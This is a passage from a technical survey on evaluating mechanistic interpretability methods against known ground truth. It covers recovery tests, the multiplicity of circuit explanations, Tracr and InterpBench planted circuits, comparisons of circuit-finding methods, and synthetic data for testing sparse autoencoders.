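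A recovery test can score a proposed set of modules against the real ones by counting, over every pair of transistors, how often the two groupings agree about whether the pair belongs together. With ten modules of equal size, a random grouping agrees with the true one on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, of pairs, since most pairs are apart in both groupings. The score should therefore measure agreement beyond chance. The tester can then feed new inputs to each module and check whether the proposed description predicts its outputs. Neither test covers the order in which the chip uses its modules to carry out an instruction, so this needs a separate score.

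### Short descriptions and the feeling of understanding

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) asks what is missing when we know every weight of a trained network. Lillicrap and Kording can compute anything about such a network, but they say that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to explain how it tells a cat from a dog. They think we lack a compact description of it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a comparably short way to evaluate a position in Go. Researchers who tried to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, couldn't readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and nobody could read the result as an explanation.

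Lillicrap and Kording suspect that no short explanation exists for systems of this kind, because most of what the systems know comes from a complicated world. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns carry them, and no general rule implies these facts. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying what can be described briefly, which is the architecture, learning rule and objective that produced the network. For brains, this means studying development and learning.

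The balloon argument is persuasive when applied to a complete account of everything a network can do, but weaker when applied to an account of one narrow ability. Lillicrap and Kording accept that good short models exist where the world is simple, as for the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when our heads move. They also say we may eventually be able to understand a network trained on ImageNet. Lindsay thinks it reasonable to expect that both networks and brains have some description shorter than a list of all their weights and activity. She adds that if extensive analysis of networks fails to find one, neuroscientists should treat the failure as a finding.

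We can't judge an account by its length alone. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, it isn't obvious that a zip file gives anyone a better understanding than the original file. They want compression that helps people understand, and we can't measure that by counting bits. We would have to give an account of the system to some people and not to others, and see which group is better at predicting the system's behaviour or finding its faults.

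We can't just ask people whether they understand, either. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who warns that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". A neuroscientist looking at the chip's tuning curves without knowing the chip might well have felt this pleasure. A known system lets us compare how convincing an account feels with whether it is right.

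### What a recovery test can score

| Criterion | Does scoring need the ground truth? | Possible measure | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring and parameters (Marr's implementation level) | Yes | Precision and recall for links, error for parameters | What the parts do for the whole |
| Variables and steps (Marr's algorithmic level) | Yes | Match between the recovered and true variables and their order | Whether other algorithms would fit as well |
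| Problem solved (Marr's computational level) | Yes, at least the designer's specification | Agreement between the stated and the true function | Why this is the right problem to solve |
| Hierarchy of modules | Yes | Agreement between groupings beyond chance, error in each module's predicted output | How the modules work together over time |
| Repair | No | Share of faults fixed, number of changes needed | Whether the repairer knew why the change worked |
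| Replacing a part | No | Change in the whole system's behaviour after the swap | How the original part works inside |
| Predicting new interventions | No | Error on interventions that played no role in building the account | Whether the prediction comes from an account of the parts |
| Short description | No | Length in bits at a given accuracy | Whether a person can follow it |
| Usefulness to a person | No, but it needs a study with people | How much better people do at a task with the account than without it | Whether the account is true |

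Criteria that don't need the ground truth still need access to the system. To test a prediction about silencing a group of neurons, a researcher must be able to silence them. A known system such as a simulated chip makes this easier because anyone can run a million interventions on it, but this advantage is separate from having a known answer to compare with.

### Hard cases for the criteria

An account can do very well on one criterion and badly on the others. The chip's wiring diagram, which was complete and correct, is an extreme case. Jonas and Kording discuss an earlier analysis in which an algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into types by their connections, and the types made some sense. One type contained the transistors that hold a value from one clock tick to the next, and another contained those that control the registers. But none of this brought Jonas and Kording close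 to explaining how the chip works.

Because we know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, the diagram was still enough to simulate the chip and predict everything it does, without any account of what the parts are for. The simulator can predict the effect of any lesion, and in that sense it passes the test of predicting new interventions, but only by running the whole chip again. In Gurushankar and Grover's terms, it preserves the system without summarising it.

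A weaker kind of prediction covers only the outputs, and an account of the steps can predict these correctly and still be wrong. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to 4 by keeping a running total of 1, 3, 6 and 10, while another multiplies 4 by 5 and halves the result. The two methods agree for every whole number, so comparing outputs for different inputs can't show which one a machine uses. They do give different results if we change an intermediate value. Adding 1 to the running total after the third step makes the first program give 11, while adding 1 to the product before it is halved makes the second give 10.5. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, in which an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, in which its intermediate steps also match the model's.

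An answer can also be right but at the wrong level for its purpose. Gurushankar and Grover give a simplified example from the brain's reward network, in which one region sends signals to two others. Activity in a "hotspot" of this region raises its output, and activity in a "coldspot" lowers it. This account is correct, but it leaves out whether the output is the hotspot's activity minus the coldspot's or divided by the coldspot's. Suppose a doctor wants to reduce both output signals by the same fraction. If both are differences, one change to the source that feeds the coldspot is enough. If one is a difference and the other a ratio, the doctor may have to intervene in two places. An arrow diagram with plus and minus signs would get a perfect score in a recovery test that scored only the direction of each effect, but the doctor couldn't use it to choose between these interventions.

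Using only one kind of intervention can mislead in a similar way. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals barely changed the answer, because their activity was nearly constant across questions. The model does need these neurons, but the tests gave no evidence that they hold information about a particular city.

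### When several explanations fit

Every row of the table that needs the ground truth assumes there is one right answer, but a network may have several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which an input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. The network therefore copies X through two redundant paths.

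Now look for a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking whether the output stays the same. The circuit containing only A passes, and so do the circuit containing only B and the one containing both. A rule that we should prefer the smallest circuit removes the pair but leaves a tie between A and B. Interventions on single nodes break the tie, as we can see by setting X to 0 and forcing one node to 1:

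| | Output for ordinary inputs | Output when A is forced to 1 | Output when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Copies X | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | Copies X | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | Copies X | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | Copies X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes behaves like the network in every column. The preference for small circuits had thrown it out.

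Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough that they could check every possibility. They trained the networks on logic functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and tried two common strategies. One starts by finding a circuit that gives the right outputs by itself, then identifies which logic gate each of its neurons computes. The other starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for places that could hold its variables, checking them with interchange interventions.

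One network with two hidden layers of three neurons each contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, giving 45,543 explanations from this strategy alone. Only two algorithms were tested with the other strategy, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit with one reading. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped at about four functions.

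The setting inflates these numbers somewhat. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the small random noise that the researchers added, so there are very few cases an explanation could get wrong. The 85 circuits also didn't have to be minimal, so some of them may contain others. However, the search left out the least sparse circuits in the larger experiments, which lowers the count. Even a much smaller number would be a problem for anyone who expects one answer. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This doesn't prove that the whole network has that many, because they couldn't search the earlier layers.

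Yavuz also found something similar in language models, using questions that need two steps, such as naming the villain of a story by way of its main character. The intervention gave 12 selected neurons the activity they have when the model answers only the first step, which often makes it answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question in three models. In 28 of 32 cases the full group changed which answer the model preferred, and in 17 of these 28, two subsets with no neuron in common each did so alone. This happened more often when the model was unsure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for "unsure" after seeing some of the results. The experiment shows which neurons are enough to change an answer, but not that each subset could produce the right answer without the others.

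### Accepting, narrowing or ignoring the alternatives

Some researchers think we should accept a whole class of equivalent explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task in which the model repeats a sequence it has already seen. They used the same method each time, but varied how common the words in the prompts were and ran each extraction three times. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only in rare-word circuits also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the method returns one circuit from a set of interchangeable ones.

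They also ran a recovery test to check that their procedure could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components in six of the networks. The procedure found the difference in those six. This makes the negative result more credible, though the two rules probably differed much more than the processing of common and rare words would.

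Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes the idea that differing circuits are generally interchangeable. The study varied defensible analysis choices, such as how to remove a component and how to measure the effect, while keeping the model and task fixed. The model was GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to complete sentences with the right person's name. Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and agreement between the circuits in what they did was barely above chance. The most common conclusion, from 41% of the circuits, was that the early layers are mainly responsible, followed by the late layers at 28%.

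The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and Mahale changed the settings of the analysis. A third of Mahale's circuits also had only ten of the model's more than 32,000 connections, and it would be surprising if such fragments all did the same thing. Still, anyone who claims that a circuit is one of many equivalent ones needs to show it in each case. They also need to test the circuit with only its own connections. A common evaluation method keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, and Makou and colleagues found that this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

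Another response is to demand more interventions, which worked in the example with A and B. But interchange interventions depend on a map that says which pattern of activity stands for which value of a variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if these maps can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm, so a perfect score would not be evidence for a particular algorithm. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which assumes that networks store information linearly.

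That assumption may be wrong for some networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model in which researchers have shown that a variable with a causal role is stored this way. Known systems can help settle how much freedom to allow the map between algorithm and network. A tester can try a method with the true algorithm and several false ones, and reject any kind of map that lets the false ones score as well as the true one.

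Extra interventions also can't determine which level of description to use. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is a perfectly faithful but useless interpretation of itself, and that choosing a coarser level gives a different interpretation. Two accounts at different levels can both be true, as with the adders and the logic gates in the chip. Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases by counting two explanations as conflicting only if both aim to explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, and they still find thousands of conflicting explanations.

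Finally, we might judge explanations by their use and not require a unique one. Méloux and colleagues discuss this option sympathetically, pointing out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experiments. The comparison works only if the explanations make the same predictions about everything we might want to do, and the A-only and B-only circuits don't. Someone who believed in the first would expect removing A to disable the network, but the network would keep copying X through B. Méloux and colleagues also suggest testing each explanation against several criteria at once, which would have caught this error.

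Suppose a tester's answer key for the two-node network lists only A, and a method reports B. The method's precision and recall are both zero, even though B alone can perform the whole task. If the key lists both nodes, the method has perfect precision and a recall of one half, which is fair because it found one of the two nodes. So before scoring any method, the tester has to search the known system for alternative circuits and decide whether the right answer is any one of them or all of them together.

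## Neural networks built to contain a known mechanism

Testers can avoid much of the search for alternative circuits by compiling a program into a network or training a network to follow one. Compiling makes the mechanism certain but produces an unusual network. A network trained to follow the program is more typical, but the tester has to check that it contains the intended mechanism and that no other mechanism produces its output.

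### Compiling a program into a transformer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every component reads from and adds its result to. *Attention heads* move information from one position to another, while *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs) work on each position separately. RASP is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to these two components. An elementwise instruction computes a value at each position, as an MLP can. For each position, a select-aggregate instruction selects a set of positions and averages a variable over them, as an attention head can.

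*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The paper's main example, a program called frac_prevs, works out at each position what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. It creates a variable, is_x, which is 1 where the token is x and 0 elsewhere, then averages is_x over every position up to and including the current one. For the input x, a, c, x, is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

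The compiler first draws a graph of the program, which here runs from the tokens to is_x to the answer. It then lists every value each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. With at most three tokens, for example, the answer can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Next, the compiler translates each instruction separately, turning is_x into an MLP and the averaging into an attention head. The head uses is_x, so it has to come after the MLP. The architecture alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so the network has four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

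Finally, the compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream and writes out the weights. The residual stream for frac_prevs holds 14 numbers at each position, of which twelve describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds the answer. The correct circuit consists of one MLP, one attention head and the connections that join them to the input, the output and each other.

Gradient descent would almost never produce a network like a compiled one, in which most of the weights and activations are zero and no two variables share a direction. Many researchers think trained networks store more variables than they have directions, so the variables overlap, which they call *superposition*. A method could find the circuit in a compiled network just by listing the components that have any nonzero weights, but this wouldn't help with a trained network.

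Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained a single matrix to do this while keeping the network's outputs and each layer's activity close to the original. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in overlapping directions. But layers that did nothing before compression still did nothing afterwards.

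### Training an ordinary network to follow a program

*Interchange intervention training* (IIT) starts from an ordinary network with random weights. The trainer chooses in advance which components of the network should play the part of each variable in the program. Training then uses the interchange interventions that researchers otherwise use for testing. Write Swap(M, b, s, V) for the output of a model M on a base input b when its variable V has the value it would take on a source input s. If H is the program, N the network and Π(V) the components assigned to V, the loss is

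L(IIT) = Σ Loss( Swap(H, b, s, V), Swap(N, b, s, Π(V)) ),

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs and Loss measures how far apart two outputs are. In words, changing a variable in the program and changing its counterpart in the network should have the same effect.

The program frac_prevs can be run on the base input x, a, c, x and the source input a, x, x, a. Replacing the base input's is_x values (1, 0, 0, 1) with the source input's (0, 1, 1, 0) changes the program's answers to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The network must give the same answers when the trainer copies the activity of its is_x component from the source run into the base run. A second loss term, Loss(y_b, N(b)), where y_b is the correct output for the base input b, keeps the network accurate when no activity is copied.

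IIT never intervenes on the components that stand for nothing in the program, so these can still affect the output. *InterpBench*, the 2024 benchmark by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, illustrates this with a program that computes 3x + 2. In an invented version of the example, a network adds up the outputs of three components. Component A, which stands for the program's one variable, gives 3x + 2, while B gives x and C gives −x. On a base input of 1, the network correctly outputs 5. Swapping A's value for the one it has when x is 4 gives 14, as it should, so the IIT loss is zero. But swapping B's value for the one it has when x is 4 gives 5 + 4 − 1, or 8. A method would therefore have some justification for reporting B as part of the mechanism, but this would be scored as an error because B is not in the answer key.

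*Strict interchange intervention training* (SIIT) adds a penalty for this:

L(strict) = Σ Loss( y_b, Swap(N, b, s, U) ),

where U is any component that stands for nothing in the program. Swapping U should leave the correct answer unchanged. In the example, B and C would each incur a penalty until they stopped depending on x.

Even the strict loss allows an outside component to add a constant. If A gives 3x and another component D always gives 2, swapping D changes nothing. Outside components can also back each other up, so that swapping one at a time has no effect. For the networks they trained later, Gupta and colleagues chose each outside component with a probability of one half and swapped all the chosen ones at once. This discourages backups, but the 16 networks in their main evaluation were trained with the earlier procedure, which swapped one outside component at a time.

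### Checking that the planted circuit is the real one

InterpBench contains 86 networks. Gupta and colleagues made 85 of them from RASP programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 from an existing collection called TracrBench. The other network implements a simplified version of a circuit for completing sentences with the right person's name, which other researchers had found by hand in GPT-2 small. The 16 networks in the main evaluation compute things like bracket balance, spam detection and frac_prevs. Their compiled versions usually have one or two attention heads per layer. The InterpBench networks have up to four, so that some heads can lie outside the circuit.

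The researchers trained these 16 networks until, on a validation set, each network agreed with its program on every intervention and swapping a component outside the mechanism never changed the answer. They then swapped each component separately on test data and counted how often the output changed. In 14 of the 16 networks, no outside component changed more than about 1% of outputs. The largest effect was 9%, from an outside component in frac_prevs. Networks trained without the strict loss often had outside components with large effects, so the strict loss helped.

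In the network for the program that returns its input, at least one planted component in the circuit had an effect that rounds to zero. A method that leaves this component out loses points, even though its answer seems correct.

These tests use the same kind of swap that the training used, so the networks were likely to pass them. Gupta and colleagues also tried two other ways of removing a component. Replacing a single outside component's activity with its average over the dataset again had almost no effect, but setting it to zero had an effect in half of the 16 networks. In the bracket network, half of the outside components each changed at least 75% of the outputs when zeroed, and one changed all of them. In the spam network, zeroing the planted components changed nothing, but zeroing one outside component changed 10% of outputs.

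Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the planted circuits "are not entirely true", and add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable anyway. Component D shows how both can be right. It always outputs 2, so it passes the swap test, but it fails the zero test because the network needs that 2. D belongs to the mechanism if the mechanism includes everything the output needs, but not if it includes only what carries information about the input. The answer key uses the second definition, so any method that works by zeroing components will score worse, even if it does what it was meant to do.

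A harder test of the planted circuits was to replace all the components outside them with their averages at once. Accuracy fell below 90% in nine of the 16 networks. The frac_prevs network got no answers within the allowed error of 0.05 and only 84% within 0.25, a large error when every answer lies between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues point out that so many changes at once can push a network into states it never normally reaches, and that realistic networks have the same problem. But if the outside components only added constants, replacing them with their averages would change nothing. So some of them vary with the input or the position, and the network depends on them jointly in a way that single swaps don't reveal.

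The planted circuit thus describes the effect of changing one component well, but describes how the rest of the network behaves as a group less well. The evidence for it is still much better than the evidence for most circuits found in trained models.

### Checking that the networks are realistic

Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of one matrix in several networks that all compute frac_prevs. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, to measure how much each network's weight distribution differed from that of a conventionally trained network. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the strictly trained one.

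They also ran ACDC, one of the circuit-finding methods described below, on all three kinds of network. They removed whatever it rejected at various settings and recorded how accuracy changed. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation between these changes and those in the conventional network was 0.80 for the strictly trained networks and 0.57 for the compiled ones. ACDC also usually found the planted circuit more easily in compiled networks, which supports the worry that compiled networks are an easy test.

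These checks make a reasonable case that the networks resemble small networks trained on the same single task. A language model performs many tasks with shared components, while each InterpBench network performs only one. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders because a network with one task has too few features for the autoencoders to separate.

### Five methods on sixteen networks

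The five methods in the 2024 evaluation are meant to find the connections that matter to a task by comparing the network's behaviour on an original input with its behaviour on an altered one.

- ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from the altered input and discards the connection if the output barely changes.
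- Node-level subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components it can switch off without harming the output, with a penalty for each component it keeps.
- Edge-level subnetwork probing does the same for connections.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of replacing a connection's signal without actually replacing it. If m is the signal on the original input, m′ the signal on the altered one and g the gradient of the score with respect to the signal, the estimate is (m′ − m) · g. One pass forwards and one backwards give estimates for all connections together, along with a run on the altered input.
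- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient at several points between the original and altered cases, which takes longer.

Gupta and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC over connections. For each pair of methods, they reported a p-value and an effect size, which is the chance that a randomly chosen score from the first method is higher than one from the second. An effect size of 0.5 means no difference.

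| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat node-level probing and plain EAP. Its lead over edge-level probing was statistically significant but too small to matter much. Gupta and colleagues conclude from the last row that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC. Sixteen networks are too few to establish that, although an effect size so close to 0.5 suggests any difference is small.

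In an earlier comparison by its developers, ACDC looked about as good as subnetwork probing. That comparison used few tasks, and for the tasks in trained models its answer keys were circuits that people had found by hand. Gupta and colleagues examined one such key, the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. Swapping a component inside the circuit changed 2.8% of outputs on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, but some outside components had more effect than some inside ones. Swapping the first-layer MLP changed 99.9% of outputs, but the key omits it because the people who found the circuit hadn't studied it.

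Errors in the key pull every method's score towards chance. Suppose a fraction α of the connections that the key assigns to the circuit don't belong there, and a fraction β of the others do. If these mistakes are unrelated to how a method scores the connections, a true AUROC of A is measured as 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(A − 0.5). With illustrative values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, two methods whose true AUROCs are 0.95 and 0.75 appear to score 0.77 and 0.65. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12, which could easily be too small to distinguish from noise with only a handful of tasks. Errors in the key can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier comparison also included a few compiled networks, whose keys were exact.

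### Whether failure on these networks counts against a method

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that can't find accurate circuits in its networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This argument from failure holds only if InterpBench's networks are no harder for the method than those language models are.

Their own findings raise a doubt about that. When they inspected the strictly trained networks by hand, they found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks to 100% agreement. They suggest the small gradients could explain why subnetwork probing and plain EAP, which rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC, which doesn't.

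An invented example shows how EAP could fail. Suppose a network's score rises with a signal m until m reaches 1 and is flat after that. The signal is 3 on the original input and 0 on the altered one, so replacing it lowers the score from 1 to 0. The gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates the effect as (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. EAP-IG averages the gradient over points from 3 to 0. The gradient is 1 over a third of that distance and 0 over the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which is the true effect. This fits the 2024 result, in which EAP-IG did well on the networks where EAP did badly. The realism check couldn't have caught the problem, because it compared the networks through ACDC and through their weights.

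Conventional training can also produce flat regions, so small gradients are a reason to trust EAP less on any network that fits its task almost perfectly. But few large language models fit a task as exactly as the InterpBench networks do. A gradient method's low score on InterpBench might therefore reflect the training recipe more than the method.

Later results support this doubt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a new network with a planted name-completion circuit and also tested the methods on four ordinary language models. The ordinary models had no known circuit to check against, so they measured how closely each method's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour over a range of circuit sizes, with 0 as the best score. On the name task, EAP, which had clearly done worst in the 2024 comparison, scored 0.03 on GPT-2 small and 0.01 on Llama-3.1 8B, close to the best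 methods. Random circuits scored about 0.75. At least by this measure, dropping EAP because of the 2024 result would have meant losing a competitive method.

Exact patching gave even odder results. It replaces the signal on each connection in turn and measures the effect directly, so it avoids EAP's approximation. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.02, the best of all. On the planted network its AUROC was 0.28, well below chance. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.72, so its scores did contain information about the circuit, but in the wrong direction. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow. They also note that it tests each connection alone, which can miss the effects of removing several together. Neither obviously explains a reversed ranking.

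Reproducing a model's behaviour is a weaker test than recovering its mechanism, so EAP's success on the ordinary models doesn't prove that it found the right circuits there. Still, the "worst-case" label is too strong. Failure on a planted network is strong evidence against a method only if the tester has ruled out features of the planting that interfere with that method. Small gradients are one such feature for EAP and subnetwork probing, and constants in components outside the planted circuit are another for methods that set activity to zero. A failure by ACDC would be stronger evidence, because ACDC uses the same kind of replacement that the training used. How components are removed also matters beyond InterpBench, since *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods when researchers judge circuits by behaviour.

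### Where the rankings stand in 2026

Like exact patching, node-level attribution patching did badly on Mueller and colleagues' planted network. This method, which scores whole components, had an AUROC of 0.30, or 0.62 with integrated gradients. The other edge-level methods scored much closer together. The version of EAP-IG that averages over activations had the highest score, 0.81, and three versions of EAP scored from 0.73 to 0.78. The version of EAP-IG that averages over inputs scored 0.71, even though it did best on average on the ordinary models. Random scores got 0.44 when chance is 0.5, which gives some idea of how far off a result from a single network can be. The gaps between the leading methods are too small to rank them.

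Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* They reran the five methods from 2024 on 16 networks, 15 from InterpBench and one they trained themselves on a TracrBench program. They first had to clean up the benchmark. Of the 84 program-based networks they considered, one was defective and 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others, so InterpBench offers far fewer independent tests than its size suggests. Many of the programs apply a single function to every element, such as squaring, cubing or taking the sine, so it isn't surprising that they often need the same circuit.

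They also tried to plant 30 more TracrBench programs by the strict method. Twenty-one of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program on new inputs, one program didn't compile in time, and the other eight were usable. Networks that pass this check may be the ones whose programs are easy to plant, and they could be easier to analyse too.

The table shows how the five methods did on the same 16 networks. For the last two columns, Tan and colleagues limited each method to a circuit no larger than the true one.

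| Method | Median AUROC | Average precision (mean) | Median precision at true size | Median recall at true size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.581 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.615 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.487 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.855 | 0.509 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.848 | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

ACDC and EAP-IG still lead, as in 2024, and node-level probing is still behind. The main change is that plain EAP is now close to the leaders. Its mean AUROC is only 0.896, well below its median, so it probably still fails badly on a few networks. Tan and colleagues didn't investigate why it did so much better than before. They used a different selection of networks, and separate validation networks to decide whether each method should rank connections by raw or absolute scores, which may have helped. Whatever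 the reason, small gradients can't generally prevent EAP from working on strictly trained networks.

Which methods score best also depends on how the tester draws the curve behind the AUROC. The figures in the table use every possible cut-off for the EAP methods and 16 settings for the others. Tan and colleagues prefer to use circuits of ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. With this version, EAP-IG has the highest median and ACDC drops behind it. In a network with 262 connections, the two smallest sizes allow no connections, so this version gives little information about the connections a method ranks highest.

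A method can also have a high AUROC and still make many mistakes. The median true circuit contains 5.7% of the connections, or about 15 out of 262. Suppose a method ranks 12 false connections above all 15 real ones and the other 235 below them. Its AUROC is 1 − 12/247, or 0.95, but its top 15 connections include only three real ones, for a precision of 20%. The actual methods did better than that, but when limited to as many connections as the true circuit has, their best median recall was 0.586. Even the best method would therefore typically miss about four in ten of the circuit's connections, in small networks with one task each.

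These methods may have difficulty partly because they all give each connection a single score or decision. Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two connections as the effect of replacing both minus the sum of the effects of replacing each alone. In the network that copies X along two redundant paths, the whole effect is in the interaction, so EAP would give both paths a score near zero. Tan and colleagues prove that when two signals enter the same input of a component, a small change to both produces an interaction that depends on the curvature of the network's response at that input, which EAP's linear estimate leaves out.

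Much of the newer work on circuit finding instead ranks methods by how well their circuits reproduce a model's behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports eight methods from three teams, including ensembles that merge the scores of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. The published rankings use the same kind of behavioural score as Mueller and colleagues. A method that ranks higher on such a score is not necessarily better at finding a known mechanism. In Tan and colleagues' rerun, edge-level subnetwork probing was second only to ACDC at reproducing behaviour, scoring 0.047 against EAP's 0.168 (lower is better), but it was well behind EAP at identifying the planted connections.

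Tan and colleagues also use planted circuits in a new way, as training data. They trained a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between items, on 25 networks with known circuits, then tested whether it could find the circuits in the other 16. Its median AUROC, measured at the ten fixed sizes, was 0.946, and fell to 0.926 when it couldn't pass information between connections. With circuits limited to the true size, its precision and recall were lower than those of ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG. The researchers took care to keep networks with similar programs or circuits from appearing in both the training and test sets. But all the networks came from the same strict training procedure, so the graph neural network could have learned signs of how the circuits were planted, and this test wouldn't reveal that.

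## Artificial data with known features, and the test of sparse autoencoders

Single-task networks like InterpBench's are unsuitable for testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so researchers usually generate activity without a network, from directions they choose to serve as features. Nothing computes with these features, so the data contains no mechanism, but the tester knows which features are present in each sample and how strongly.

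### A sparse sum of known directions

The generating model treats activity x as a list of n numbers built from m features:

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and cᵢ is its strength. The sum is sparse because only a few of the bᵢ are 1 at a time. With many more features than dimensions, the formula assumes superposition. It also assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network stores each concept as a direction.

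An SAE tries to run this sum backwards from x alone. Its encoder computes a set of latents z = σ(Wx + b), where σ sets most of them to zero. Each latent has its own direction dⱼ, and the decoder adds them up, with a constant, to get the reconstruction x̂ = Σ zⱼ dⱼ + b′. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂ while keeping the number of active latents low. If all goes well, each dⱼ ends up matching one of the fᵢ. The types of SAE differ mainly in how they choose the active latents:

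- Standard SAEs add a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest latents for each sample.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest latents across a batch of samples, so the number can vary from one sample to the next.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka SAEs put the latents in order and require the first group to reconstruct the activity alone, then a larger group, and so on. This pushes common, general features to the front.
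- Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what remains unexplained.

*Explained variance* measures reconstruction as 1 minus the ratio of squared error to the variance of x, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Testers can compute it on a real network, but they need the true features to measure recovery. For each fᵢ, they can find the latent whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A stricter version pairs latents and features one to one and averages the similarity of the pairs, which gives the *mean correlation coefficient*, or MCC. Testers can also treat each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and compute the precision (P) and recall (R) of its firing. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R).

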